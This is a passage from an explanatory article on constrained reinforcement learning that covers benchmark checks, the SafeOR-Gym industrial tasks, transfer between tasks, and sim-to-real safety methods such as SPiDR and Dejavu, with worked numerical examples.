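A pass on the new task alone is strong evidence of sound code only if faulty programs almost always fail. Under that assumption, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 40% to 6%. But if the cost limit doesn't bind, a program that ignores cost can pass as often as a sound one. If both pass half the time, the chance of a fault stays at 40%.

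The calculation also assumes that, among faulty programs, those that pass the benchmark are as likely to fail the new task as those that don't, and that the same is true among sound programs. This is unlikely to be exactly true. A sound program that passes the benchmark probably has better settings than one that doesn't, which could also help it on the new task. If sound programs that pass the benchmark fail the new task only 20% of the time, the 12% becomes 26%.

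The benchmark also has to be good at catching faults. If faulty programs pass it 50% of the time instead of 10%, a program that passes the benchmark and then fails the new task has a 41% chance of being faulty, about the same as before any test.

The order of the two tests doesn't affect the probabilities. An engineer whose program fails on the new task and then passes the benchmark also ends up with a probability of 12%. Running the benchmark first helps because, with these numbers, 42% of programs fail it, and the engineer can repair them before they use up time in the new environment or damage a real machine.

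### Benchmarks may not resemble the new domain

In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested how well results carry over between two similar versions of a task in which a one-legged robot called Hopper has to hop forward. The version in OpenAI Gym, an older collection of tasks, ends the episode when the robot falls over. In the DeepMind Control Suite version, the episode continues after a fall, and the robot has one more joint.

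In a comparison of the Gym and DeepMind versions of Hopper, with 30 seeds per method on each, SAC did well in the Gym version and struggled in the DeepMind version. MBPO and ALM, which learn a model of how the environment behaves, matched or beat SAC in the Gym version but earned no reward in the DeepMind version. If results can differ this much between two versions of Hopper, results from a simulated robot among hazards may be a poor guide to how a method will perform on a power grid.

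This is a serious objection to choosing a method by its benchmark rank, but a much weaker one to using a benchmark to check code. A program that updates its multiplier in the wrong direction does so in every environment, so a benchmark can expose the error without resembling the new domain, as long as it runs the same parts of the program.

The Hopper results illustrate the attribution argument. If an engineer had run MBPO only in the DeepMind version, a reward of zero would have looked like a bug. Because the same method worked in the Gym version, a basic coding error is an unlikely explanation.

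Voelcker and colleagues want researchers to study what each benchmark represents rather than give up benchmarks. They distinguish benchmarks from the simulator an engineer uses to develop a controller for a particular robot. A benchmark tests a way of producing policies, while the simulator has to produce a policy that works on that robot. An engineer needs both, and a good result on one can't replace a test on the other.

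### Researchers overfit to benchmarks

Overfitting here means adjusting a method to the quirks of its test tasks until its scores overstate how well it would do elsewhere. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is particularly vulnerable to this and recommend testing on several environments drawn from a distribution. Castro similarly warns that the focus on benchmark scores in more recent work can make methods hard to transfer to new problems.

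Castro also gives examples of fragile benchmark rankings. SimPLe's inventors reported that their method beat an older one, Rainbow, on Atari games with little training data. Rainbow performed much better once other researchers tuned it properly. In Castro's own experiments, whether Rainbow ranked above its predecessor, DQN, depended on which games he included.

Overfitting is a good reason not to expect a high benchmark score to carry over to a new domain, but it also makes a low benchmark score more informative. If researchers have spent years tuning a method to a benchmark, and an engineer's implementation fails there with the published settings, the implementation is probably wrong.

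The engineer can overfit too, by changing the settings until a faulty program happens to pass. In the worked example, more than 10% of faulty programs would then pass, and the benchmark would lose much of its value. Writing down the settings and the passing score before running the check is safer.

### Benchmarks take time

Good comparisons require a lot of computation. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers now commonly test agents on dozens of tasks, each with the equivalent of 30 days of experience, and that experiments this large often leave too little computing time for reliable statistics.

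In *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran eight algorithms on 14 simple tasks, about 334,000 times for each algorithm-task pair, to estimate the true averages. They then drew smaller samples to see what an ordinary experiment would have found. They conclude that, when every task has equal weight, bootstrap intervals are unreliable below about 100 seeds per pair. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more if no algorithm was clearly ahead and the task weights didn't favour any algorithm.

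These numbers apply to ranking similar algorithms. Checking one program takes far fewer runs. On the easiest *CRAX* goal task, PPO's cost is about 100 and PPO-Lagrangian's is about 25, so a program that ignores cost would stand out after a few runs. One PPO run of 500 million steps on the reaching-arm task takes 13 minutes on a fast graphics processor, so ten take a little over two hours. The same check would take longer on slower suites.

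Jordan and colleagues object to benchmarks mainly because they can show that an algorithm worked but not why, and less because of the computation they require. They recommend small, controlled experiments to find out how an algorithm behaves, and would keep benchmarks as "sanity or scaling checks". This fits the attribution argument, and also suggests that an engineer should start with tasks even simpler than the standard suites.

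### When the new environment is the only relevant one

Sometimes no benchmark shares the new environment's important features, such as an unusual machine or a new kind of cost function. The engineer can still test the basic code on a standard task, but also has to create reference points in the new environment.

The do-nothing policy and the unconstrained baseline again help to identify an idle agent and a limit that doesn't bind. Two more policies cover the other cases:

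- An agent trained only to reduce cost shows roughly how low cost can go. If it stays above the limit, the limit may be impossible, although the agent may also have failed to learn.
- A scripted policy that breaks the rules on purpose tests the cost function. If the script keeps the robot too close to a dummy for ten steps, the recorded cost should rise by exactly the amount that the rule prescribes.

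If people or an older controller already do the job, their reward and cost are useful references as well.

The engineer can also shrink the environment until the best policy can be computed. The warehouse could become a grid of a few squares with a lane and a detour, small enough to solve with a linear program. With the invented numbers and a cost limit of 25, the best reward is 88.75. The multiplier is 0.75 because crossing the lane earns 3 more reward and adds 4 to the cost. The linear program can also find the lowest possible cost, which shows whether any policy can meet the limit in the small version. The learning program should then reach the same answers, using as much of the real cost code as possible.

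An experiment by Jordan and colleagues shows why it helps to test on a problem whose best possible result can be calculated. Their agent moved around a grid of four rooms with two goals, and its moves went astray a third of the time. Because the problem was small, they could calculate the best possible result from every square and compare each learned policy with it. None of the exploration methods they tested came close to the best result across the whole grid, even after 100 runs of each. They suspect that a fixed step size was partly responsible. Reward from the usual starting square is a poor guide to this kind of failure because it depends mainly on the squares the agent visits often.

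Finally, the engineer can turn one environment into several. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues recommend problem generators, programs that produce many versions of a task by varying the conditions the agent should handle. For the warehouse, a generator might vary the number of people, the width of the lane and the position of the shelves. The engineer can tune on some versions and keep the others for the final test.

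Changing one feature at a time also helps. Voelcker and colleagues suspected that results on the two Hoppers differed mainly because the Gym version ended the episode after a fall, so they switched this off. MBPO then performed poorly, but SAC and ALM got about the same reward as before. Early endings therefore couldn't explain most of the difference.

Changing the cost limit is an especially useful variation because the direction of the effect is predictable. In the small warehouse, the best rewards at limits of 0, 10, 25 and 40 are 70, 77.5, 88.75 and 100, and limits above 40 change nothing. Nobody can calculate these values for the full warehouse, but loosening the limit can never lower the best possible reward there. If the trained agent's reward clearly falls across many seeds when the limit is loosened, something is wrong with the training.

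However, variants of one environment are not independent tests, because they usually share a simulator and a cost function. A mistake in either affects all of them. The centimetre error, for example, would produce a perfect score in each of ten versions of the warehouse.

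## How methods perform when the domain changes

Different versions of a warehouse pose the same kind of problem, but moving a method from simulated robots to a power station changes the actions, the reward and the rules all at once. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tests constrained methods on problems like the power station. It introduces nine tasks from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, and runs eight of OmniSafe's algorithms on them. These algorithms already have published results on robot tasks, so a failure on the new tasks is more likely to come from the task or the settings than from a basic coding error.

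Most of the tasks are deterministic, so an ordinary optimisation program, called a solver, can calculate the highest reward possible without breaking any rule. This provides a known result for tasks with far too many states to solve as a CMDP. Ramanujam and colleagues count a task as solved to "reasonable optimality" if a method gets within 35% of the solver's reward and keeps its cost below 25.

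### Running generators for a day

In the unit commitment task, the agent runs five generators for 24 hours. The state consists of each generator's current output and recent on/off history, plus a demand forecast. Each hour, the agent's action sets which generators will be on in the next hour and how much power each will produce.

The reward is the negative of the operating bill. For each hour $t$, the bill adds up

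$$\sum_i \bigl(a_i p_{i,t}^2 + b_i p_{i,t} + c_i\bigr) + \text{switching} + C^{LS} s_t + C^R \max(0,\; R - \text{spare}_t).$$

The first term is the cost of producing $p_{i,t}$ units of power with generator $i$, where $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ are fixed cost coefficients. "Switching" covers starting generators up and shutting them down. The variable $s_t$ is the demand that the generators fail to meet, $R$ is the spare capacity the system should keep in reserve, and $C^{LS}$ and $C^R$ are the charges for falling short of demand and of the reserve, respectively.

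The cost penalizes actions that would violate the generators' physical limits. A generator must stay on for a minimum time before it shuts down and stay off for a minimum time before it restarts, and its output can change only at a limited rate. The cost for an hour is $P(n + e)$, where $n$ is the number of generators the agent tries to switch on or off too soon, $e$ is the total amount by which the output changes it requests exceed the limit, and $P$ is a penalty factor.

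In the power supply task, unmet demand lowers the reward but adds nothing to the cost, so a policy could leave customers without power and still count as perfectly safe. In another of the nine tasks, scheduling repairs at a plant that supplies gases, unmet demand does count as cost. A reader who knows only that a method stayed within the cost limit can't tell whether it met demand.

A unit commitment episode has only 24 steps, so if $P$ were 1, an agent could try one forbidden switch every hour and stay within the usual limit of 25.

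### When the simulator corrects the agent

In Safety Gym, a robot that heads for a hazard drives into it, whereas in the unit commitment task, the simulator corrects forbidden actions before they take effect. Suppose a generator is producing 100 megawatts and its output can rise by at most 30 an hour. If the agent requests 180, the generator produces 130, and the agent incurs a cost for the other 50. If the agent tries to shut down a generator too early, the generator stays on and the agent incurs a penalty.

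The simulator corrects forbidden requests before carrying them out, so the simulated generator never breaks its limits. The cost therefore measures forbidden requests rather than damage, and the reward depends on both the policy and the correction. Requests for 140 and 180 megawatts are both corrected to 130 and lead to the same bill, so only the cost gives the agent a reason to ask for less. A policy with a high cost may do no harm at a real power station that has the same correction built in. Without that correction, the policy will face situations that never arose in training.

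The way a simulator corrects impossible requests also matters. In the blending task, the agent buys liquids, mixes them in tanks and sells the products, and the experimenter can choose among three types of correction. Suppose a source tank holds 10 units and the agent tries to send 15 to one blender and 5 to another. The "prop" option scales the flows down to 7.5 and 2.5, while "disable" sets both to zero. With "none", the flows stay as they are, but the simulator still stops the source tank's level from falling below its minimum. According to the published formulas, the blenders then receive 20 units although the tank held only 10. The agent is penalized for this, but it also has 10 extra units to sell.

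Ramanujam and colleagues used the "prop" option for their main blending results. Repeating the task with a different option is a different test, even if the algorithm and limit are the same. It would help to log requested and executed actions separately, since a low cost with few corrections is much better evidence of a safe policy than a good reward that depends on constant correction.

### Which methods met the limit

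The main comparison covers seven of the nine tasks, one of them in two versions, for a total of eight cases. TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in five cases, CPO in four, and CRPO, P3O and FOCOPS in three each. The other three methods, which learn from stored experience, did worse. SAC-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in two cases, while a PID version of SAC and a Lagrangian version of DDPG, an older method of the same type, did so in one each.

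These totals make the methods look better than they are, because all eight had a cost of zero on the inventory task, where the agent orders stock for a supply chain. Their rewards on that task ranged from −14,387 for SAC-Lagrangian to 7,599 for CRPO, while the solver reached 11,266. A simple rule that orders a fixed amount whenever stock falls below a threshold earned 10,949, about 97% of the optimum and far more than any learned policy. Without the rule and the solver for comparison, CRPO's reward might have looked like a success.

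Performance on the robot benchmarks predicted some of these results. TRPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the limit on average in Safety Gym, and it has the best safety record here. CPO exceeded the limit on nearly every Safety Gym task but has the second-best safety record here. P3O performed best on more tasks than any other method in the comparison by Tomilin and colleagues, but it didn't reach a reasonably optimal solution in any of these eight cases.

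Results can also change a lot within the same industry. The main version of unit commitment leaves out where power is produced and used. A harder version spreads the five generators over a network with four connection points and five transmission lines, and adds costs for overloading the lines. The table gives the operating bill and the cost for both versions.

| Method | Bill, no network | Cost, no network | Bill, network | Cost, network |
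|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 218,334 | 9.2 | 553,465 | 4.2 |
| FOCOPS | 220,312 | 0 | 589,754 | 0 |
| CPO | 236,553 | 5.6 | 319,469 | 0 |
| CRPO | 236,989 | 8.6 | 313,897 | 0 |
| P3O | 556,101 | 0 | 1,035,242 | 0 |
| SAC with PID | 221,922 | 41.7 | 390,289 | 153.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 298,228 | 153.1 | 414,884 | 195.9 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 337,153 | 108 | 575,239 | 216 |

Without the network, the solver's bill was 197,258, and TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS came within 12% of it. With the network, the bills for CPO and CRPO were only a little over half as large as those for TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS. An engineer who chose FOCOPS based on the simpler version would have chosen badly for the harder one. P3O had a cost of zero on both versions, but its bill without the network was 2.8 times the solver's, probably because it left a lot of demand unmet, although the published totals don't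 break the bill down.

The scores are averages over ten test episodes, but in a deterministic task every episode has the same demand, so the agent can memorise a single day's schedule. Good scores are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and failures are more informative because the agent practised on the same problem every time.

One version of the repair task adds some randomness by letting each compressor fail up to two days early. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rose only slightly, from 19.9 to 21.4. CRPO's rose from 25.6 to 103.2, but CPO's fell from 29.6 to 7.9. Uncertain failure times shouldn't make the rules easier to obey, so CPO's improvement may be mostly chance.

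Ramanujam and colleagues also choose a best method for each case, which can be misleading. They rescale reward and cost to lie between 0 and 1, combine them using every weighting from pure safety to pure reward, and pick the method that wins over the widest range of weightings. On the deterministic repair task, this procedure picks SAC-Lagrangian and the PID version of SAC, whose cost of 11,461 is more than 450 times the limit. They acknowledge that rescaling can hide large differences in cost. The Safety Gym ranking rule would have placed both below TRPO-Lagrangian, the only method within the limit.

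### Why the scheduling tasks were hard

No method came reasonably close to optimal on blending, on two batch-scheduling tasks in a chemical plant, or on hourly production at an air separation plant, where every method's cost was above 11,000.

The blending results are particularly poor. Five methods earned almost nothing and still had safety costs between 180 and 270, while the other three had safety costs above 32,000. If the tanks started within their bounds, all eight methods did worse on safety than an agent that bought, moved and sold nothing, which would have broken no rules.

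An agent may find it hard to discover how to do nothing in this task. The network outputs a number from −1 to 1 for each pipe, where −1 means no flow and 1 means maximum flow. An untrained network with outputs near zero opens every pipe about halfway. For a robot, an output of zero often means no force, so an agent can become idle much more easily.

During training on blending, CPO, CRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian quickly stopped breaking the limits on tank levels, but they increasingly broke the rule against filling and emptying a blender at the same time. The separate counts for each rule reveal this tradeoff, which a single cost curve can hide because it shows only the net effect.

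Ramanujam and colleagues blame the structure of these problems. In a robot task, a slightly different action usually has a slightly different result, but in a scheduling task, a small change in a batch size can make the batch impossible or tie up equipment that a later job needs. Constrained methods follow gradients, which are a poor guide to these jumps in reward and cost, and the Lagrange multiplier then reacts to noisy cost estimates. Some violations also appear many steps after the decision that caused them, so the agent can't easily learn which decision to change.

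This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. Unit commitment also has on-off decisions, and several methods solved it, so sudden jumps alone don't make a task unsolvable. A more direct test would replace the all-or-nothing decisions in the batch tasks with gradual ones and keep everything else the same.

On the first batch task, CPO, CRPO, P3O and TRPO-Lagrangian all finished with a cost of exactly 71, although their rewards ranged from −12 to −33. CPO, CRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian also had a cost of 71 on the second. Four different methods would be unlikely to fail by exactly the same amount for unrelated reasons. One possibility is that the way agents enter their actions forces some cost on them. The formulas scale every request to lie between a job's minimum and maximum batch size, except for a very narrow band of outputs that the simulator treats as zero. If the minimum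 is above zero, an agent may be almost unable to request nothing while the equipment is busy, and it then incurs a cost for an impossible request. The solver's plan shows that the plant can obey the rules, but a learning agent may not be able to express that plan reliably.

### Two transfer problems

When a method fails on a scheduling task, it's hard to tell which change caused the failure, because everything changed at once. Ray and colleagues proposed two transfer problems that are easier to interpret, because each changes only the safety requirements or only the task.

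If a robot that already delivers parcels must start keeping a greater distance from people, the reward stays the same but the cost function changes. A test should record how far the robot's cost exceeds the limit $d$ after the change and how long it takes to fall back within it. Lowering $d$ without changing the cost function is a milder version of the same problem.

If the robot must instead collect rubbish while keeping the same distance as before, the reward changes but the cost function doesn't. To detect whether the robot forgets safe habits, a test should compare its cost just before the change with its cost throughout the new training, because a score taken only at the end would miss a temporary lapse.

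Ray and colleagues conjecture that rules carry over between tasks better than goals do. Even if they are right, a policy that obeyed a rule in one task may break it in another. For example, a robot that avoided people by following one safe route may fail to avoid them anywhere else.

### Starting without a constraint or with an easier task

Tomilin and colleagues created an extreme case of changing requirements by switching from plain PPO to constrained methods halfway through training on the hardest level of four tasks.

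They compared this with a curriculum, in which a constrained method trains for a third of the steps on the easiest level, then a third on the middle level and a third on the hardest. Both approaches used the same total number of steps as direct training on the hardest level.

| Task | Easier levels first | Unconstrained PPO first |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot reaching goals | No improvement | No improvement |
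| Arm reaching for a target | Better for every method except the PID version | Every method except FOCOPS broke the limit |
| Walker stepping between hazards | Better | Better |
| Humanoid under a height limit | Better | No improvement |

The curriculum helped on three of the four tasks. Starting from PPO helped only on the walking task, where direct training made agents too cautious. Both approaches may have worked there because an agent that can already walk has less to learn when the constraint is added.

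The results for the arm show the danger of learning the task first. PPO doesn't train the arm to avoid hazards, and most of the constrained methods couldn't correct this in the remaining steps. The curriculum started with four hazards and increased to seven and then ten, so the agent had to account for them from the start.

In the humanoid task, plain PPO stays within the cost limit on the easiest level, so the curriculum also began with a constraint that hardly mattered. But the curriculum then lowered the ceiling in two steps, while the agents that started from PPO faced the lowest ceiling all at once. Gradual tightening may explain the difference in results. Training PPO on the hardest level and then introducing the height limit in stages could test this.

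Neither result is a general recipe, since neither approach helped with the goal task. Starting from PPO is suitable only in a simulator, because the first half of training doesn't take cost into account.

### Adapting without retraining

In the experiments above, the agent adapts by changing its network's weights. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose weights stay fixed after initial training. The agent's input includes a record of its earlier episodes in the new environment, with their rewards and costs. If it hit an obstacle in the first episode, it can use that record to avoid the same place in the second.

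Their method, SCARED, trains the agent on sequences of $K$ episodes and aims to keep the average cost of every episode within the limit. With $G_k$ and $C_k$ as the total reward and cost of episode $k$, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\Bigr] - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C_k] - d\bigr),$$

and adjusts $\lambda$ according to the episode with the highest average cost. Suppose the limit is 25, the first episode costs 40 on average and the second costs 10. An ordinary multiplier applied to the total would see no violation, because the excess of 15 and the shortfall of 15 cancel out. SCARED penalises the 15 in the first episode, which is important because an agent is most likely to hit something before it knows the layout.

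Moeini and colleagues prove that if this procedure converges, the resulting policy is the best one that meets the limit. The proof assumes that each update finds the best possible policy, so it gives no guarantee for a real network in an unfamiliar layout.

In the simplest test, the agent searches a 9 by 9 grid for a goal. It knows its own position but can't see the goal or the obstacles, and it receives a penalty of 1 for stepping on an obstacle. Obstacles and goals are mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in testing. The probability of an obstacle at distance $x$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-\alpha x}$ in training and $e^{\alpha x}$ in testing. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, a square next to the centre is about 105 times as likely as a corner to contain an obstacle in training, and the ratio is reversed in testing.

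This is harder than moving goals at random, since an agent that has practised all over the grid can often handle a new goal by combining what it learned nearby. But it may be easier at first, because the agent starts at the centre and has more open space around it in the test.

Moeini and colleagues also ran a version with simulated robots and a separate test where robots had to run at speeds they hadn't trained on. In all these environments, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell as it gained experience, without any change to its weights. SafeMeta, one of two comparison methods that do update their weights in the new environment, earned higher rewards on the running tasks but didn't reduce its violations.

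The methods were also tested with different cost limits without retraining, which is a milder way to change the safety requirements. SCARED takes the remaining budget as an input, much as Sauté does. With a larger budget, it took more risks and earned more reward, and nearly all its episodes stayed within the budget. The other methods didn't adjust in this way.

One comparison method, which learns by imitating recorded training runs of PPO-Lagrangian, shows that success on a simple task may not carry over. On the grid, it improved its reward and reduced its cost with experience, although more slowly than SCARED. In the robot version, which has the same hidden goals and obstacles but realistic movement, its reward improved but its cost did not fall. On the ant running task, its cost rose and its reward fell.

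Even SCARED was tested on a much smaller change than the move from robots to power stations. The goals and obstacles moved, but the kinds of task and harm stayed the same. None of these experiments tests an agent on a completely different task under the same rules, such as pushing boxes after it has learned to reach goals. Safety Gym would suit this test well because its goal and pushing tasks can use the same robots and hazards.

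## Testing a trained policy before it acts in the new environment

In most of these experiments the new environment was another simulator, so a policy that failed to adapt did no damage. On a real robot it could, so an engineer first has to decide whether to run the policy at all. This section covers that decision for a trained policy that is moved to a new environment without retraining.

Real motors may be stronger than simulated ones, floors may be more slippery, and commands may take longer to arrive. This sim-to-real gap is a particular problem for constrained policies, whose costs are often just under the limit. If the limit is 25 and a policy has a cost of 24 in simulation, a 10% increase on the real robot brings the cost to 26.4, which is over the limit.

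Running the policy in the new environment and counting its unsafe steps tests its safety directly, but an unsafe policy will cause harm during the trial. A short trial also proves little, since ten episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of 26%. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) pointed out that research on moving policies between domains had mostly tried to reduce the data needed in the new environment and had neglected what can go wrong when a policy first runs there, before any adaptation.

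Engineers can reduce this risk by preparing the policy for the gap during training. They can also estimate the policy's real cost from data that a different, safe policy collected.

### Training in many simulators

Domain randomisation trains one policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different physical settings such as friction or motor strength. If $\xi$ stands for the settings of one version, the constrained problem becomes

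$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[J_R^{\xi}(\pi)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[J_C^{\xi}(\pi)\bigr] \le d.$$

The limit applies to the average cost over all versions, so a policy can pass even if it is dangerous in one of them. Suppose a policy has a cost of 10 on a floor with good grip and 40 on a slippery floor. If both are equally common in training, the average is 25 and the policy passes, but its cost on a real slippery floor is 40.

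Domain randomisation can also fail when the simulators are all wrong in the same direction. *SPiDR* (Yarden As, Chengrui Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single choice between a risky and a cautious action. Either action may lead to a state where the agent earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 on every later step. In one version, the cost limit allows a 55% chance of reaching that state. The risky action leads there 55% of the time in every simulator and the cautious one 50%, so domain randomisation picks the risky action, which earns more and appears to meet the limit exactly. In reality, both probabilities are just five percentage points higher, so only the cautious action is safe.

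Widening the range of settings doesn't always help. When As and colleagues widened the range of a simulated race car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policy still broke the limit in the test environment.

### A penalty where simulators disagree

SPiDR, the method that the same paper introduces, makes the agent more careful wherever the simulators make different predictions. At each step, $n$ simulators with different settings predict the next state from the current state $s$ and action $a$. SPiDR measures how much the predictions vary and adds a multiple of this to the cost:

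$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \omega\, v(s,a), \qquad v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \operatorname{Var}\bigl(s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j}\bigr).$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is simulator $i$'s prediction for the $j$th number in the next state, and $\omega$ is a penalty weight. Suppose four simulators predict that a robot will move 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres. The variance is 0.005, so with $\omega = 5$ the penalty is 0.025. If they predict 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 metres on a slippery patch, the variance is 0.2 and the penalty is 1, equal to the cost of one unsafe step. The rest of training stays the same, so SPiDR works with standard constrained methods. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep cost within the limit and added little to the training time.

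The safety proof uses a different penalty, based on the largest distance between any simulator's predictions and the real system's behaviour. If a policy meets the limit with that penalty included, its real average cost is also within the limit. The proof requires that small differences in the state have a limited effect on future cost and that some policy can meet the limit with the penalty included.

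Calculating the ideal penalty requires real data, so SPiDR uses disagreement among the simulators' predictions instead. To show that disagreement is an adequate substitute, As and colleagues assume that the real system behaves much like the average of the simulators and that no simulator is far from that average. They also assume that states stay within a bounded range and that the predictions always vary at least a little. Even with these assumptions, their bound includes an extra term for the remaining mismatch, which disagreement doesn't measure.

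The assumption about the real system is the hardest to check. If every simulator leaves out the same motor delay, their predictions may be wrong but close together, which makes the penalty small where the robot needs it most. There is some evidence that SPiDR can handle errors shared by all the simulators. In one test, all the training simulators used a simple model of a race car, while the test simulator included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. SPiDR was the only one of four methods that met the limit.

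As and colleagues also tried SPiDR on a real remote-controlled car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. On the Go1, the safety limit applied to joints entering the outer quarter of their range. They tested each policy in five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but clearly broke it on both machines, while SPiDR met it on both. SPiDR also did the task better on the car, because the other policy often overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR never fell, while a rival method called RAMU, with its default settings, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

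These results are impressive, but the runs after the first one also matter. To choose $\omega$, As and colleagues start with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost of an unsafe step. They then run policies on the real robot, lowering $\omega$ in stages until the real cost is close to the limit. The first run is safe if the starting value is high enough, which the engineer has to judge from experience with the simulator. Each later stage runs a less cautious policy on the robot, so the procedure still involves some of the trial and error that the engineer wanted to avoid.

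### Training with disturbed actions

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) first trains a policy called the guide in a simulator or laboratory. The guide receives costs but no rewards, so it learns only how to stay safe. It then helps to train a second policy, called the student, on the real task. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) object in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* that earlier work made this kind of transfer safe only if actions had the same safety consequences in both environments. This is unlikely with a real machine.

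*Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia, 2024) aims to make transfer safer by disturbing the guide's actions during training. For example, if the guide tries to turn ten degrees and the disturbance makes it turn fifteen, the guide has to learn to keep farther from hazards. Zubia and colleagues report that in their 2025 experiments, the policies withstood changes in dynamics and were safe after the transfer.

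Disturbing the policy's actions is a reasonable way to simulate a stronger motor or a slippery floor, which both change the effect of an action, but a poor way to simulate a faulty sensor or a new kind of obstacle. The engineer also has to guess how large the disturbances should be, just as with SPiDR's penalty weight.

### Estimating a new policy's cost from an old policy's data

Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out, in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, that SPiDR's guarantee covers a training procedure, not an engineer's particular policy and machine. Their method, Dejavu, tests the particular policy. It needs an incumbent, a policy that already runs safely in the real environment. The new policy, or candidate, trains in simulation and acts in the real environment only after it passes the test.

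The test uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the candidate would choose more often than the incumbent, and less to those it would choose less often. If $\pi$ is the incumbent and $\tilde\pi$ the candidate, the weight at step $t$ is

$$w_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

Suppose a robot can go fast, at a cost of 1, or slow, at no cost, at each step of a two-step episode. The incumbent goes fast 20% of the time and the candidate would go fast 40% of the time. In one recorded episode, the robot went fast and then slow. The first weight is $0.4/0.2 = 2$, and the second is $2 \times 0.6/0.8 = 1.5$. Ignoring discounting, the weighted cost is $2 \times 1 + 1.5 \times 0 = 2$. The recorded cost of 1 counts double because the candidate would go fast on the first step twice as often as the incumbent.

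| Recorded episode | Probability under incumbent | Weights | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 0.04 | 2, 4 | 6 |
| Fast, slow | 0.16 | 2, 1.5 | 2 |
| Slow, fast | 0.16 | 0.75, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Slow, slow | 0.64 | 0.75, 0.5625 | 0 |

The average weighted cost is $0.04 \times 6 + 0.16 \times 2 + 0.16 \times 1.5 = 0.8$, which equals the candidate's true average. The incumbent's average is 0.4. The engineer can therefore learn, without running the candidate, that its average cost would be twice the incumbent's.

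In a long episode, the product of all these ratios can become enormous. Dejavu therefore caps each weight at $w_{\max}$ and stops counting after $H$ steps. The estimate from one episode is

$$X = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \min(w_t,\, w_{\max})\, c_t.$$

The cap can only lower the estimate, so it can make a candidate look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess set it at about 2.72. In the example, this reduces the weighted cost of the fast, fast episode from 6 to 4.72 and the average from 0.8 to 0.75. If the limit were 0.78, a test with enough data would promote this candidate even though its true cost is over the limit. The guarantee therefore assumes that no weight exceeds the cap.

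Dejavu's training penalises the candidate for differing from the incumbent, to keep the weights small. The two policies have to be very similar, because 101 steps in a row with a ratio of 1.01 are enough to exceed the cap. Ratios above and below 1 usually offset each other, but a big improvement still has to be made through a series of small changes.

### When the candidate passes

An average from recorded episodes could be low by luck, so Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound $U_n$ from the first $n$ episodes. It promotes the candidate when

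$$U_n + e_H \le d, \qquad e_H = \frac{\gamma^H c_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a step and $e_H$ allows for the worst that could happen after step $H$.

An ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a number of episodes chosen in advance. If the engineer checks the bound after every batch and stops as soon as it looks good, the chance of a mistake grows. Dejavu's bound holds at all sample sizes at once, so the engineer may stop at any time.

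It works like a series of bets. First, Dejavu divides $X$ by its largest possible value to get a number $Y$ between 0 and 1. To test whether the average of $Y$ could be as high as $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the results will be lower. After each episode, the gambler's capital changes by a factor of

$$1 + b\,(m - Y),$$

where $b$ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the result. If the true average is $m$ or higher, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the engineer can rule out $m$ once the capital reaches 20. The upper bound is the highest average that the bets haven't ruled out.

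This can take a lot of data even for a candidate that never incurs a cost. In one experiment, a simulated half-cheetah robot has a discounted cost limit of 5, and the largest possible $X$ is about 272, so the limit corresponds to $m \approx 0.018$. A cost-free episode raises the capital by only about 0.9%, since Dejavu also restricts the size of the bets. At the first test's error level of 1.875%, the capital has to reach 53.3, which takes 427 consecutive cost-free episodes. A candidate that incurs some cost needs more episodes, especially if its average cost is close to the limit.

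With $\gamma = 0.99$, the allowance $e_H$ is a negligible 0.004 for 1,000 steps but 36.6 for 100 steps. One of the published experiments uses 100 steps and a cost limit of 1.4, so no candidate could pass the condition as written. Presumably the program counted no cost after an episode ended, which would make the allowance zero, but anyone implementing the formula first needs to settle whether those later costs count.

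### Sharing the risk of error between tests

An engineer who keeps improving a robot will test many candidates. The chance of at least one mistake across all the tests is at most the sum of each test's chance of a mistake. If each test has an error level of 5%, this upper limit reaches 100% after twenty tests and no longer guarantees anything.

Dejavu avoids this by fixing a total error budget $\alpha$ and giving each test a smaller share than the last. In the simplest version, the level for test $k$, counting from zero, is

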